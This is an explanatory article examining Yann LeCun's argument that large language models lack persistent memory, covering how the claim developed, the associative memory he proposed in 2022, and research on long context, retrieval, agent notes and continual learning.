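# Yann LeCun's argument that large language models lack persistent memory

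## What does LeCun say that language models lack, and what does he mean by memory?

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He is a prominent critic of the idea that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will grow into human-level AI. He uses "human-level AI" to mean machines with all the intellectual abilities of people, and he avoids the more common term "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is specialized.

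LeCun often argues that people and animals understand the physical world, have persistent memory, reason, and plan, and that LLMs do none of this properly. Persistent memory is the ability to store an experience, keep it after the episode ends, and retrieve and revise it later. Whether LLMs lack it depends on where one looks for it.

### Where a language model keeps information

An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. LeCun described the process in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). During training, the network predicts tokens it cannot see, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct tokens more probable. In use, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software picks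 a token, favouring the probable ones, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve tasks, but it still produces its answers through this loop.

In symbols, the network computes

*p*(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ ; *w*)

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tokens so far and *w* stands for the weights. Apart from the element of chance in picking a token, anything that influences the next word has to be in *x* or in *w*.

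A language model's weights store a large amount of information from training. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a set of lecture slides, puts a typical training set at 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day. The weights last as long as anyone keeps the file, but developers normally freeze them before release, so a conversation doesn't change them. The weights also don't store facts as separate entries that someone could look up and correct, since a single fact is spread over many numbers.

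The tokens *x* have to fit into the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that she is allergic to peanuts. For the rest of that conversation, the remark is part of *x* and can affect every answer. When she opens a new conversation on Tuesday, the model has the same weights, but its context window no longer contains the remark.

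Information can also be stored outside the network, in a database, in a folder of notes or on the web. A program searches this store and copies what it finds into the context window, which is called retrieval. If the chatbot brings up the allergy on Tuesday, it is usually because some software saved a note on Monday and later copied it into the window.

An outside store can both last and change during use, whereas the weights last but stay fixed, and the window's constantly changing contents are temporary. However, the network benefits from the store only when the right passage reaches the window. LeCun does not draw these distinctions himself, but most of the disagreement about his claim is over which of the three should count as the model's memory.

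### The claim in his own words

The podcaster Lex Fridman asked LeCun why LLMs would not take us all the way to superhuman intelligence. LeCun listed four "essential characteristics" of intelligent beings, the second of which was "the ability to remember and retrieve things, persistent memory". He said LLMs "can do none of those" or "can only do them in a very primitive way".

That second half changes the claim considerably. A single counterexample would refute the claim that LLMs have no memory, but whether their memory is primitive is a question of degree, and LeCun offered no measure of how much memory would be enough. He went on to say that LLMs "don't really have persistent memory", where "really" again allows that they may have some.

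He also conceded to Fridman that LLMs are "certainly useful" and that people can build a whole ecosystem of applications around them, though they are "missing essential components" for human-level intelligence. Later in the interview he said that an LLM has accumulated a lot of knowledge and retrieves its answer rather than thinking about it, so he evidently does not deny that the weights store knowledge.

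LeCun did not argue the point about memory. Straight after the list, he compared the amount of text for an LLM, about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, with the roughly 10¹⁵ bytes that reach a child's visual cortex in four years. That is an argument about learning how the physical world works. Even if it is right, it doesn't show whether LLMs can remember.

### How memory joined the list

Persistent memory was a late addition to LeCun's list of what language models lack. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the position paper that sets out his research programme, LeCun (2022) names three main challenges for AI research, and persistent memory is not among them. Machines must learn to represent the world, predict and act largely by observation; they must reason and plan in ways compatible with gradient-based learning, the standard way of training neural networks; and they must represent perceptions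 and plans at several levels of abstraction. The paper's proposed design includes a memory module, but LeCun does not present memory as something that LLMs in particular lack.

In the paper's closing discussion, under the heading "Scaling is not enough", LeCun gives two main reasons why larger LLMs will not reach human-level AI. They work on tokens, which suits text but not continuous signals such as video, and they are capable of only very limited reasoning. He does not mention memory in this passage, although it would have been the natural place to raise it.

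LeCun (2023) put the word "remember" in the subtitle of *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, but memory was still not among the three challenges he listed. His complaint about LLMs on those slides was that they "have no common sense & they can't plan their answer".

LeCun (2024) used the phrase "persistent memory" in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at the University of Washington on 24 January 2024. His list of what future systems need includes "Systems that have persistent memory", with the gloss "Large-scale associative memories" underneath. An associative memory compares a query with a set of keys and returns the values attached to the most similar ones. The deck still included the old slide, which lists three challenges but not memory, directly before a slide on which he asked for it.

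When LeCun (2024) presented the next version of *Objective-Driven AI* at Harvard on 28 March, he had revised his complaint about LLMs to "no common sense, no memory, & they can't plan their answer". So he added memory to the complaint at some point in those two months, around the time of the Fridman interview. The slides include no new experiment or argument for the change.

LeCun repeated the point regularly after that. In May 2024 he told the Financial Times that LLMs "do not have persistent memory", according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence*. In February 2025, at an event on AI, science and society in Paris, he again included memory among the things that future systems need. The transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* has "consistent memory", probably a mishearing, since his earlier and later slides have "persistent". The American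 Bazaar quoted the full list of four in 2025, along with a remark that developers deal with memory by attaching something to the LLM or making the model bigger. LeCun's (2025) slides from that September still included the gloss about large-scale associative memories.

### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun made most of these statements while working for Meta, which develops LLMs. He was the founding director of its AI research laboratory from 2013 to 2017 and its chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to Brown University's *2026 Lemley Lecture Featuring AI Pioneer Yann LeCun* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. He is now executive chairman of his new company, AMI Labs. AMI stands for Advanced Machine Intelligence, which was already his name for his research goal at Meta.

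AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026), dated 10 March, announces a funding round of $1.03 billion and mentions persistent memory in its first sentence. The company's homepage lists four aims for its systems: to understand the real world, have persistent memory, reason and plan, and be controllable and safe. Unlike the earlier list of four, this one combines reasoning and planning and adds safety, but memory is still second. The company calls understanding the real world its "main goal", and the rest of the homepage explains world models, which are learned models that predict the next state of the world from its present state and an action. The homepage doesn't explain memory further.

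LeCun's own statements in 2026 also give memory little attention. He opened a talk at Brown University on 1 April with five questions about why AI compares so badly with animals, covering housework and driving, continuous data, the cost of training agents, solving new problems at first sight, and common sense. Memory appears later, in one line of a list of what AMI Labs wants to build, as "persistent memory (factual, working, episodic, procedural)". These terms come from psychology, where episodic memory stores particular events, procedural memory stores skills, and working memory holds what the current task requires. Working memory is short-lived by definition, so it is odd to list it as "persistent", and LeCun does not explain on the slide how the four kinds would fit together.

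In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), published in the journal *Daedalus*, James Manyika of Google asked LeCun what the limitations of LLMs are. LeCun answered that there are "essentially three". His first point was that nobody can predict every detail of noisy real-world data, so a system has to find an abstract representation in which to predict. His second was that a pure LLM has no world model with which to search for a good course of action. His third was that developers have to train LLMs on answers to the questions they expect, and there are always more questions. Manyika had asked with science in mind, which may have shaped the answer. Even so, it is hard to believe that LeCun regards memory as a central defect of LLMs when he did not mention it here.

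His later statements have a similar emphasis. On 24 April LeCun (2026) wrote on X, "I never said LLMs were not useful", adding that they are particularly useful with all the "bells and whistles" that developers attach to them. He objected that a future full of robots needs AI that understands the physical world and anticipates the consequences of its actions. In September he gave a keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference. In 雷峰网's edited Chinese version of the speech, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he measures intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn quickly. In Seoul on 12 October he granted that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics, but pointed out that nobody has yet built a robot that can complete tasks without any training, or a fully self-driving car. IT之家's Chinese report of the talk, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), does not mention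 memory.

LeCun has defended his views on world models and planning at length for years, but he has offered very little argument for his claim that language models lack persistent memory. The claim may still be right, but anyone who wants to assess it first has to work out what he means.

### Three things the phrase could mean

LeCun's slides give little support for reading his argument as the most familiar complaint, that an LLM keeps no record of past conversations. Such a model would forget a user's peanut allergy between chats. Some passages do fit this reading. In both early-2024 lectures, he described a future assistant that is familiar with our preferences and interests, and said that it would take machines that can "remember, reason, plan". The word "episodic" on the 2026 slide fits too. But he doesn't fault LLMs for forgetting their users in any of these places. The objection would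 be weak anyway, since a file of notes partly addresses it.

"No persistent memory" could also mean that a model's weights are frozen after training, so it never learns a new fact or gets better at a job through practice. LeCun does criticize LLMs for this. Since at least July 2023 his slides have included "Taking into account recent information" among the things they are not good for. (He specifies information "anterior to the last training", but must mean later than it.) However, he doesn't describe this as a lack of memory. In *Daedalus*, he discusses learning from experience as part of curiosity. A system tries an action, sees that its prediction was wrong and corrects its world model. He comes closest to connecting such learning with memory on the 2026 slide, where "factual" and "procedural" memory would plausibly cover new facts and new skills.

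LeCun also says that language models lack a lasting record of the state of the world that they can revise. A household robot might see the peanut butter on the shelf in the morning and watch someone move it to a drawer at noon. To know where the jar is that evening, the robot has to replace the morning entry with the noon one. A transcript of everything it saw would contain both locations, and the robot would have to work out each time which one was current.

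LeCun's technical writing supports this last reading best. In the 2022 paper, the world model both reads from and updates the memory, and LeCun refers to earlier networks that could use an associative memory to "store and retrieve beliefs about the state of the world". On the slides of 2023 and 2024, the system's perception module estimates the present state of the world, possibly combined with "previously-acquired information in memory", and planning starts from that estimate. Memory in this sense supplies information for planning, so the complaint about memory is less independent of the other three than it appears in the list. A system that does not plan with a world model would have much less use for the kind of memory LeCun has in mind.

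Two things still do not fit this reading. First, LeCun told Manyika that the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, is itself built from "stacks of associative memory modules". If so, LLMs already have associative memory, and what they lack must be its scale or persistence. A transformer computes its keys and values from the tokens in the context window, so they are lost when the window is cleared. Second, the module in the 2022 paper, the best evidence for this reading, is called "short-term memory". The paper has no name for a store that lasts, and when LeCun began asking for "persistent" memory in 2024, he did not say how long it should persist, or where.

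## What kind of memory does LeCun propose instead?

LeCun's 2022 position paper is still the fullest description of the memory he has in mind. It proposes an intelligent agent with six modules, one of which is a short-term memory. The perception module estimates the present state of the world from sensors, and the world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts what comes next. A cost module rates how bad a state is for the agent, an actor proposes actions, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

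### What the memory is for

To plan, the agent's actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up the costs of those states. The actor revises the series until the total is low, carries out the first action or the first few, and then plans again from the new state.

The memory holds past, present and predicted states of the world together with their costs. When the world model needs information that the sensors don't provide, it can query the memory for a stored state. It can also write to the memory to record a new state or correct an inconsistent one.

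The memory also supplies training data for the critic, which is one part of the cost module. The other part, the intrinsic cost, is built in permanently and covers things like damage or low power. The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost ahead of time. While the agent plans, the cost module stores triplets of time, state and intrinsic cost:

(τ, *s*(τ), IC(*s*(τ)))

To train the critic, the system retrieves the state at time τ and the cost at a later time τ + δ. It then adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared error

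‖IC(*s*(τ + δ)) − TC(*s*(τ))‖²

where TC(*s*(τ)) is the critic's prediction. Suppose a robot passes its charger with a low battery and runs out of power half an hour later. After training on such pairs, the critic can assign a high cost to the earlier state, so the agent can turn back to the charger without simulating the whole half hour. Some of the stored states are ones that the world model only imagined, which means that its mistakes can end up in the critic's training data too.

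LeCun compares the module to the hippocampus, though he calls his parallels with neuroscience "somewhat speculative". The comparison fits poorly with the name "short-term memory", because people with severe damage to the hippocampus can usually still remember a phone number for a few seconds but struggle to form lasting new memories. Meta AI's outline of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, lists only current and predicted states as the memory's contents and omits past ones.

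### How it reads and writes

Neural networks usually pass the state of the world from one module to the next as a single large array of numbers. LeCun considers this inefficient, because most actions change very little. If someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, only the states of the bottle and the two rooms change. He therefore proposes a memory with separate entries that the agent can update one at a time.

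Each entry *j* has a key *k*ⱼ, which identifies a thing in the world, and a value *v*ⱼ, which describes its current state. Both are lists of numbers. To read the memory, the system compares a query *q* with every key, which gives a score *a*ⱼ = Match(*k*ⱼ, *q*) for each entry. It turns the scores into coefficients and returns a weighted sum of the values:

*c*ⱼ = exp(*a*ⱼ) / (γ + Σᵢ exp(*a*ᵢ))

Mem(*q*) = Σⱼ *c*ⱼ *v*ⱼ

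Here γ is a positive constant. To write a new value *r*, the system computes the coefficients in the same way and mixes *r* into each entry in proportion:

*v*ⱼ ← *c*ⱼ *r* + (1 − *c*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ

In the paper, LeCun describes Match as a measure of dissimilarity, but his example formula for *c*ⱼ gives the largest coefficient to the largest score, so the memory would return the entries that fit the query worst. The formula makes sense if Match measures similarity.

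In the bottle example, suppose the query for the bottle scores 4 against the bottle's key and 0 against the keys of the two rooms, and γ = 1. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the denominator is 1 + 54.6 + 1 + 1 = 57.6.

| Entry | Score | Coefficient | Share of the old value that remains after one write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 4 | 0.948 | 5.2% |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.017 | 98.3% |
| Dining room | 0 | 0.017 | 98.3% |

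One write replaces nearly all of the bottle's old location and barely changes the rooms' entries. The kitchen's entry still lists the bottle, so the world model has to send a separate write to update each room.

The constant γ lets the system detect when a query doesn't match any stored key. If a query scores −4 against all three keys, the coefficients add up to only about 0.05. The system can then add a new entry with *q* as its key and *r* as its value.

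The small coefficients are a problem for a memory that is supposed to last, because every write to the bottle also replaces 1.7% of the kitchen's value. After 40 such writes, about half of the kitchen's original value is gone, even if nothing in the kitchen has changed. LeCun also allows for replacing this formula with a threshold that could set small coefficients to zero, and a persistent version would probably need one.

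### Two earlier designs

LeCun took both halves of this design from work at Facebook's AI laboratory, which he directed at the time. The read rule comes from key-value memory networks. In *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) stored facts about films as pairs, such as the key "Blade Runner directed by" and the value "Ridley Scott". Using a human-made database, their network answered 93.9% of test questions correctly, compared with 78.5% for an earlier network that did not separate keys from values. With Wikipedia articles instead of the database, the scores were 76.2% and 69.9%. The network only had to look up facts that the researchers had already loaded, so the experiment did not test whether it could keep a memory up to date.

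*Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016), which LeCun co-authored, describes a network that updates its memory as it reads a story one sentence at a time. The network keeps a small set of memory cells, ideally one for each person, object or place, and a gate on each cell controls how much a new sentence changes it. It solved all 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of simple story questions, with an average error of 0.5%. In another test, two agents moved around a 10 × 10 grid and the network had to report where they ended up. It made no errors after 40 moves, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network of the time, got 22.6% wrong.

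The older network has one advantage over LeCun's later proposal, which is that it can update its memory of an object that the current sentence doesn't mention. When it reads "Mary picked up the ball" and then "Mary went to the garden", it can update the ball's location as well as Mary's. This is possible because the gate compares the sentence with each cell's contents as well as its key, and the ball's cell records that Mary has it. LeCun's 2022 rule compares queries only with keys, so if someone puts the bottle in a bag and carries the bag away, the world model itself has to infer that the bottle's entry should be updated.

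Henaff and colleagues called their store a "dynamic long-term memory", although on the bAbI stories it covered at most the latest 70 sentences, or 130 in one task. Six years later LeCun called a very similar store short-term, so we can't infer much from either label about how long the information lasts.

### How it differs from a transformer

LeCun's remark to Manyika that transformers are stacks of associative memory modules is accurate about how they read memory. Standard attention computes a query for each token and reads the context window with the same formula, but without the constant γ. Its coefficients therefore always add up to 1, so a query that matches nothing still returns a full-strength mixture of the window's contents.

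As a transformer processes text, it adds a key and a value for each new token and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, whereas LeCun's memory replaces the bottle's old location with the new one. Overwriting saves space and avoids conflicting records, but a mistaken write can destroy correct information. The agent also loses the record of where the bottle used to be, unless it keeps a separate history.

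The triplets that train the critic would be such a history, since each includes a time. So the paper in effect describes two stores, a log of past states that the system looks up by time and a table of present states that it looks up by entity. A person needs the table to remember where the jar is now and the log to remember moving it. LeCun treats both stores as associative memories but does not explain how they would work together.

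Another difference is that a transformer's keys and values belong to tokens, whereas LeCun's belong to things in the world, such as a bottle or a room. Finally, his memory is used for planning. The world model can predict what the table would look like if the robot moved the bottle, and the cost module can rate the result. Because the real bottle has not moved, the agent must keep imagined updates separate from real ones. LeCun leaves open how it would do that.

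In principle, a language model could use this kind of memory too, because it is not specific to cameras and robots. The network that Henaff and colleagues built, for example, read English sentences.

### How long would it last?

LeCun calls the architecture and function of the memory "somewhat fuzzy" and warns that making it work for complex planning and control may be difficult. He doesn't specify its capacity or how to choose what to delete when it is full.

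Keeping the entries for years would raise a further problem. The agent uses a trained network, called an encoder, to turn what it sees into the numbers it stores and searches with. If the agent keeps learning, the encoder changes, and a query it computes next year may no longer match a key it stored today. Someone would have to either freeze the encoder, which limits what the agent can learn, or keep recomputing the old entries.

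A lasting memory would also have to update the weights. People who have driven the same route a hundred times don't recall individual trips to find their way, because the experience has become a skill. The paper includes some learning of this kind. The critic learns from stored triplets, and the agent can train a fast policy network to imitate its own successful plans, so it no longer has to plan those actions. But most of the agent's knowledge of the world would be in the world model. When LeCun describes the memory, he does not explain how old experiences would train the world model, or how the model could learn from new ones without losing what it had already learned.

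### What researchers have built so far

Most of the work on LeCun's programme has gone into the world model. He wants to build it as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which turns an observation into an abstract representation and predicts the next representation instead of the next image. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun compared this approach to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the positions of individual molecules. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, a JEPA system called V-JEPA 2-AC needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, while planning by generating images takes about four minutes under comparable conditions.

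The same approach is risky for memory because the agent can store only what the encoder keeps, and a detail that seemed useless for prediction may matter weeks later.

The JEPA planners of 2026 mostly predict from the last few frames and keep no record of earlier attempts. LeCun has worked on making them adapt during use. *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (NYU CDS, 2026), a newsletter from New York University's data science centre, describes AdaJEPA, a model by Wang, Oumayma Bounou, LeCun and Mengye Ren that responds to mismatches between its predictions and reality while it plans. Pinon, Orsini and colleagues explain in *LeMémoire* (2026) that AdaJEPA adjusts its weights on recent experience but resets them after every episode, so it does not retain what it learned.

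In *MemWM* (October 2026), Sun and Zhu added an associative memory to LeWorldModel, a small JEPA model that LeCun co-wrote. They say theirs is the first work to put such a memory into a JEPA world model for long-range prediction. The memory has ten slots and uses nearly the same read rule as the one in LeCun's paper. Average success on four simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block to a target, rose from 85.8% to 89.9%.

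That result depends on the number of slots and on how the model is trained. With 5, 15 or 20 slots, the average was between 85.7% and 86.5%, about the same as with no memory at all. It fell to 83.5% without two extra training objectives that keep the slots different from each other and in regular use. More importantly for LeCun's proposal, the model learns the contents of the slots during training and never changes them in use. The slots correspond to stages of a task, such as approaching the block or pushing it, and contain no record of what happened to the agent. In that respect they are closer to ordinary weights than to a persistent memory.

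LeMémoire, which Pinon and colleagues released in November 2026, comes closer to LeCun's proposal. They cite his paper as the blueprint, though he is not an author. Their model stores each action it takes and the outcome, and keeps these records across episodes without changing any weights. A second network compresses the records into 16 numbers that describe how the current environment behaves, such as how much friction there is, and the world model uses them in its predictions.

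In the block-pushing task, the researchers changed the simulated physics beyond anything in the training data. The model succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 50% for the same model trained without a memory. When they cleared the memory after every episode, success fell to 60%, so much of the benefit came from remembering earlier episodes. When several aspects of the physics changed at once, records from a different environment lowered the success rate to 20%, from 40% with an empty memory. LeMémoire beat AdaJEPA in most comparisons, but in a task with a cube, AdaJEPA did better on types of change absent from both models' training, with 66% against 61%.

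This is good evidence that a JEPA planner can benefit from a memory that outlasts the episode, but the memory is narrow. The model starts with an empty memory in each new environment and assumes that the physics there stay the same. Its encoder is frozen, which avoids outdated keys. The planning tests were all in simulation, and on recordings from a real robot the memory reduced prediction errors by an average of 1.3%. Most importantly, the model keeps a growing set of past events and summarizes how things move. It has no entry for the bottle that it could overwrite when someone carries the bottle to another room.

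No JEPA system published by late 2026 appears to have the full memory described in the 2022 paper, in which a planner reads and selectively overwrites entries for individual things. AMI Labs has not published a design for one either, though it may have unpublished work. In September, its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

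## Do long context, retrieval and continual learning answer the objection?

Engineers have tried three main ways to improve a language model's memory: enlarging the context window, adding retrieval from an outside store, and letting the weights change after release. How far each one answers LeCun's objection depends on whether he uses "persistent memory" to mean a record of past conversations, learning from experience, or a record of the world that the system can revise.

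### Longer context windows

In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had windows of a million tokens and Grok 4.2 had one of 256,000, according to the blogger akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces roughly 12,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens hold

1,000,000 / 12,000 ≈ 83 hours

of speech, or about two working weeks of nonstop talk. That is plenty for one conversation but not for several years with the same assistant. It is also expensive to fill, since doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons that standard attention makes between tokens.

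Models also use long texts less reliably than short ones. Early tests hid a sentence in a long document and asked about it in nearly the same words, so a model could find it by matching words. NoLiMa ("no literal matching"), a 2025 benchmark, removes that shortcut. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with Dresden, the city it is in. A chatbot needs the same sort of inference to avoid suggesting peanut sauce to someone who once mentioned carrying an adrenaline pen for nut allergies.

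*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes NoLiMa results for two small open models. As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2%, and that of Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more conventional question-answering test, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. The largest commercial models probably lose less than these two. Changing how Qwen2.5-7B encodes token positions raised its NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%, so some of the loss is repairable.

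Researchers disagree about why models do worse on longer texts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and makes models cite their evidence, attributes the problem to the difficulty of finding the right sentence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that length itself hurts performance, even when the model has found what it needs. Showing the model less text often helps in either case. In *UNREAL* (2026), a model that read only selected passages did better than one that read the full text. Wrong passages that a search had picked out as relevant did more harm than the same number of random ones. This is a problem for a personal assistant, which may have forty old conversations about dinner that all look relevant to a new question about dinner.

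A long context window also leaves most of the remembering to other software. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that long-context tests measure a single pass over supplied text, whereas a persistent memory has to store information and find it again later. Rereading the whole transcript may be good enough for a job that lasts a few days, but a household robot would still have to work out from the transcript where the jar is now.

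### Searching past conversations

In the usual form of retrieval, software cuts old text into passages, and a neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The network also embeds the new question, and the software retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This is already an associative memory, with embeddings as keys and text as values.

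ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry information from earlier chats into new ones, using some mix of saved notes, summaries and search. In a November 2025 workshop put online by AI Engineer, a conference series for developers, Jack Morris described ChatGPT's memory as a system based on embeddings.

The best-known test of such systems is LongMemEval. Its standard version has 500 questions, each about a history of roughly 40 to 60 conversations. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) follows one question through the system he is developing. The user asks how many different doctors she has visited, and three of the 45 conversations contain the evidence. A simple search missed all three, so the model answered that she had no recorded visits. A wider search found them, and the model correctly answered three.

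The best systems now get about 95% of these questions right. Chronos, a system from March 2026, scored 478 out of 500, and Chanhnourack's system scored 479 and 475 in two runs. He warns against ranking systems on such small differences, because the automatic judge changed three verdicts when it marked the same answers again. He also used all 500 questions while developing his system, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

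Seventy-two of the questions test whether a system can update what it knows, for example when a user has moved house. Chanhnourack's system got 70 of them right, which is strong evidence against the claim that an LLM with a memory store cannot keep up with changing facts. But an average history is only about 115,000 tokens, so a million-token window could hold eight of them. The test also covers only things somebody said outright, as *Beyond Recall* (2026) notes, so a system can do well without noticing habits the user never mentioned.

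### Agents that keep notes

An agent is an LLM that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. When its context window fills, the software typically has the model summarize its progress and continue from the summary. Many agents also write notes to files, which they can read and edit in later sessions.

These files come close to the memory in LeCun's 2022 paper. An agent can change a line from "jar: shelf" to "jar: drawer" without altering the rest of the file. Published JEPA planners still lack this kind of selective overwriting. The agent has to detect that the jar moved, but LeCun's world model would have to do the same.

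In *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored experience can make an agent as useful as an experienced colleague. They recorded agents working on customized websites, such as an online shop and an office help desk, and wrote 451 questions about what a regular user of those sites would know. The larger version of the test gives a memory system about 500 recorded sessions per question, or 115 million tokens (equivalent to about 9,600 hours of speech). The system takes in the sessions one by one and later selects up to 200,000 tokens of evidence. A fixed small model then answers from that evidence.

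| Memory system | All questions | Changes of state | Recurring pitfalls | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 0.8% | 13.8% | 0 |
| Embedding search | 38.1% | 40.5% | 24.2% | 0.1 |
| Embedding search plus notes | 45.9% | 47.2% | 31.0% | 0.3 |
| AgentRunbook-R (search over records, events and notes) | 57.0% | 61.4% | 34.5% | 26 |
| Codex (a coding agent that searches files) | 68.7% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 186 |
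| AgentRunbook-C (Codex with instructions and an index) | 70.1% | 70.1% | 44.9% | 140 |

The coding agents did best but needed minutes per question. They also ran on GPT-5.4-mini while the search systems ran on a smaller model, so the method doesn't explain the whole gap. When Wu and colleagues removed the raw records from AgentRunbook-R and left only its events and notes, its score fell from 57.0% to 33.5%. An agent that keeps only summaries of its work can therefore lose much of what it will need later.

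The systems were weakest on recurring pitfalls, which people tend to learn from their mistakes. Better search would not fix this completely, because Codex often failed to draw the right lesson even when it had the evidence. When Wu and colleagues gave it the right sessions as files, it answered only 52% of the pitfall questions, compared with 90% of all questions that had a valid premise.

Agents can still improve a good deal during one long task. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed research group ran agents for 12 hours on each of 134 real-world tasks. The average score of Claude Opus 4.8 closely followed the curve

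*S*(*t*) = 0.55 / (1 + (0.8/*t*)^0.93)

where *t* is the time in hours. This gives about 0.30 after one hour and 0.51 after twelve, with a ceiling of 0.55. The gains presumably came from information in the window and in files, along with the chance to make more attempts, and not from any change to the weights. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and it doesn't show that an agent starts its next task any better prepared.

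Notes also fail in more basic ways. In another AI Engineer talk, Stefania Druga of Sakana AI described agents that contradict themselves or repeat a task they have already finished. A record of the finished task may still exist, but it doesn't help if the agent doesn't check it.

### Learning after deployment

Neither retrieval nor notes change the model itself. If LeCun's complaint is that an LLM never gets better at a job through practice, the direct answer would be to keep training it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses older skills or facts when it learns new ones.

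A network with two weights can show why this happens. Suppose it computes *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1) by setting both weights to 1. It is then trained to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only *w*₁ affects that output, so training raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged. The new output is correct, but the old input now gives 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but training on the new example alone does not move *w*₂ to −1.

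The standard remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. That works in the toy case, but an LLM has trillions of tokens of old examples, and nobody can rehearse them all every time a user mentions an allergy. Another option is to freeze most of the network and train a small part of it. Titans, a design that Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published at the end of 2024, does this while the model is reading. It contains a small memory network *M* that learns to return a value *v* when given a key *k*, both computed from the current token. Leaving out a momentum term, the update is

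*M*ₜ = (1 − αₜ) *M*ₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇‖*M*ₜ₋₁(*k*ₜ) − *v*ₜ‖²

The last term, the gradient of the prediction error, shows how to change the memory's weights to reduce the error. A surprising token produces a large error and usually a large update. The number θ controls the size of the step, and α controls how quickly old contents fade. If α stayed at 0.01, only 37% of the original weights' contribution would remain after 100 tokens, so the model has to learn when to set α close to zero.

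Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans on finding facts in texts of more than two million tokens. Its memory learns during use and stays the same size however long the text is. But all the entries share the same weights, so adding one can disturb the others, and forgetting remains a problem on a smaller scale. The experiments tested memory only within a single long text. A developer could save the memory and reload it the next day, but would have to show that it stays accurate over months of unrelated conversations.

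*Nested Learning* (2025), a follow-up from Google, divides the memory into several levels that update at different rates. The fast levels adapt to the current text, while the slow ones change rarely, which protects older knowledge. The paper's model, called Hope, combines these levels with a memory that can modify itself. The researchers tested how the number of levels affected finding facts in long texts and answering questions about medical records and scientific papers. These tests are relevant to learning from a document, but they don't measure whether an assistant can learn a job over a year.

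Some companies want to train private knowledge into a model's weights instead of searching for it. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram describe a model that would know a company the way an employee of several years does. xAI has advertised weekly improvement cycles for Grok 4.2, according to akimakimov. Frequent updates would keep a model's general knowledge more current, but they wouldn't by themselves teach the model what one user said on Monday.

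### Why GPT-5 scored zero

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, offer some support for LeCun's complaint. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score models on ten equally weighted abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for storing long-term memories.

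The storage tests include remembering a limerick, a user's new body weight or the steps of an invented cipher after days' worth of other experiences. The questions must come in a new session, with external tools switched off. A model with frozen weights and an empty context window must therefore score zero. This score confirms that the network alone stores nothing new, but it doesn't measure how well the whole product remembers.

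Hendrycks and colleagues score retrieval from long-term memory separately, and both models got 4 out of 10. Each earned 4 of the 6 points for quickly producing ideas and words from memory, and none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts. So the models have a long-term memory of their training data, but it is unreliable. Their project website lists no scores for later models.

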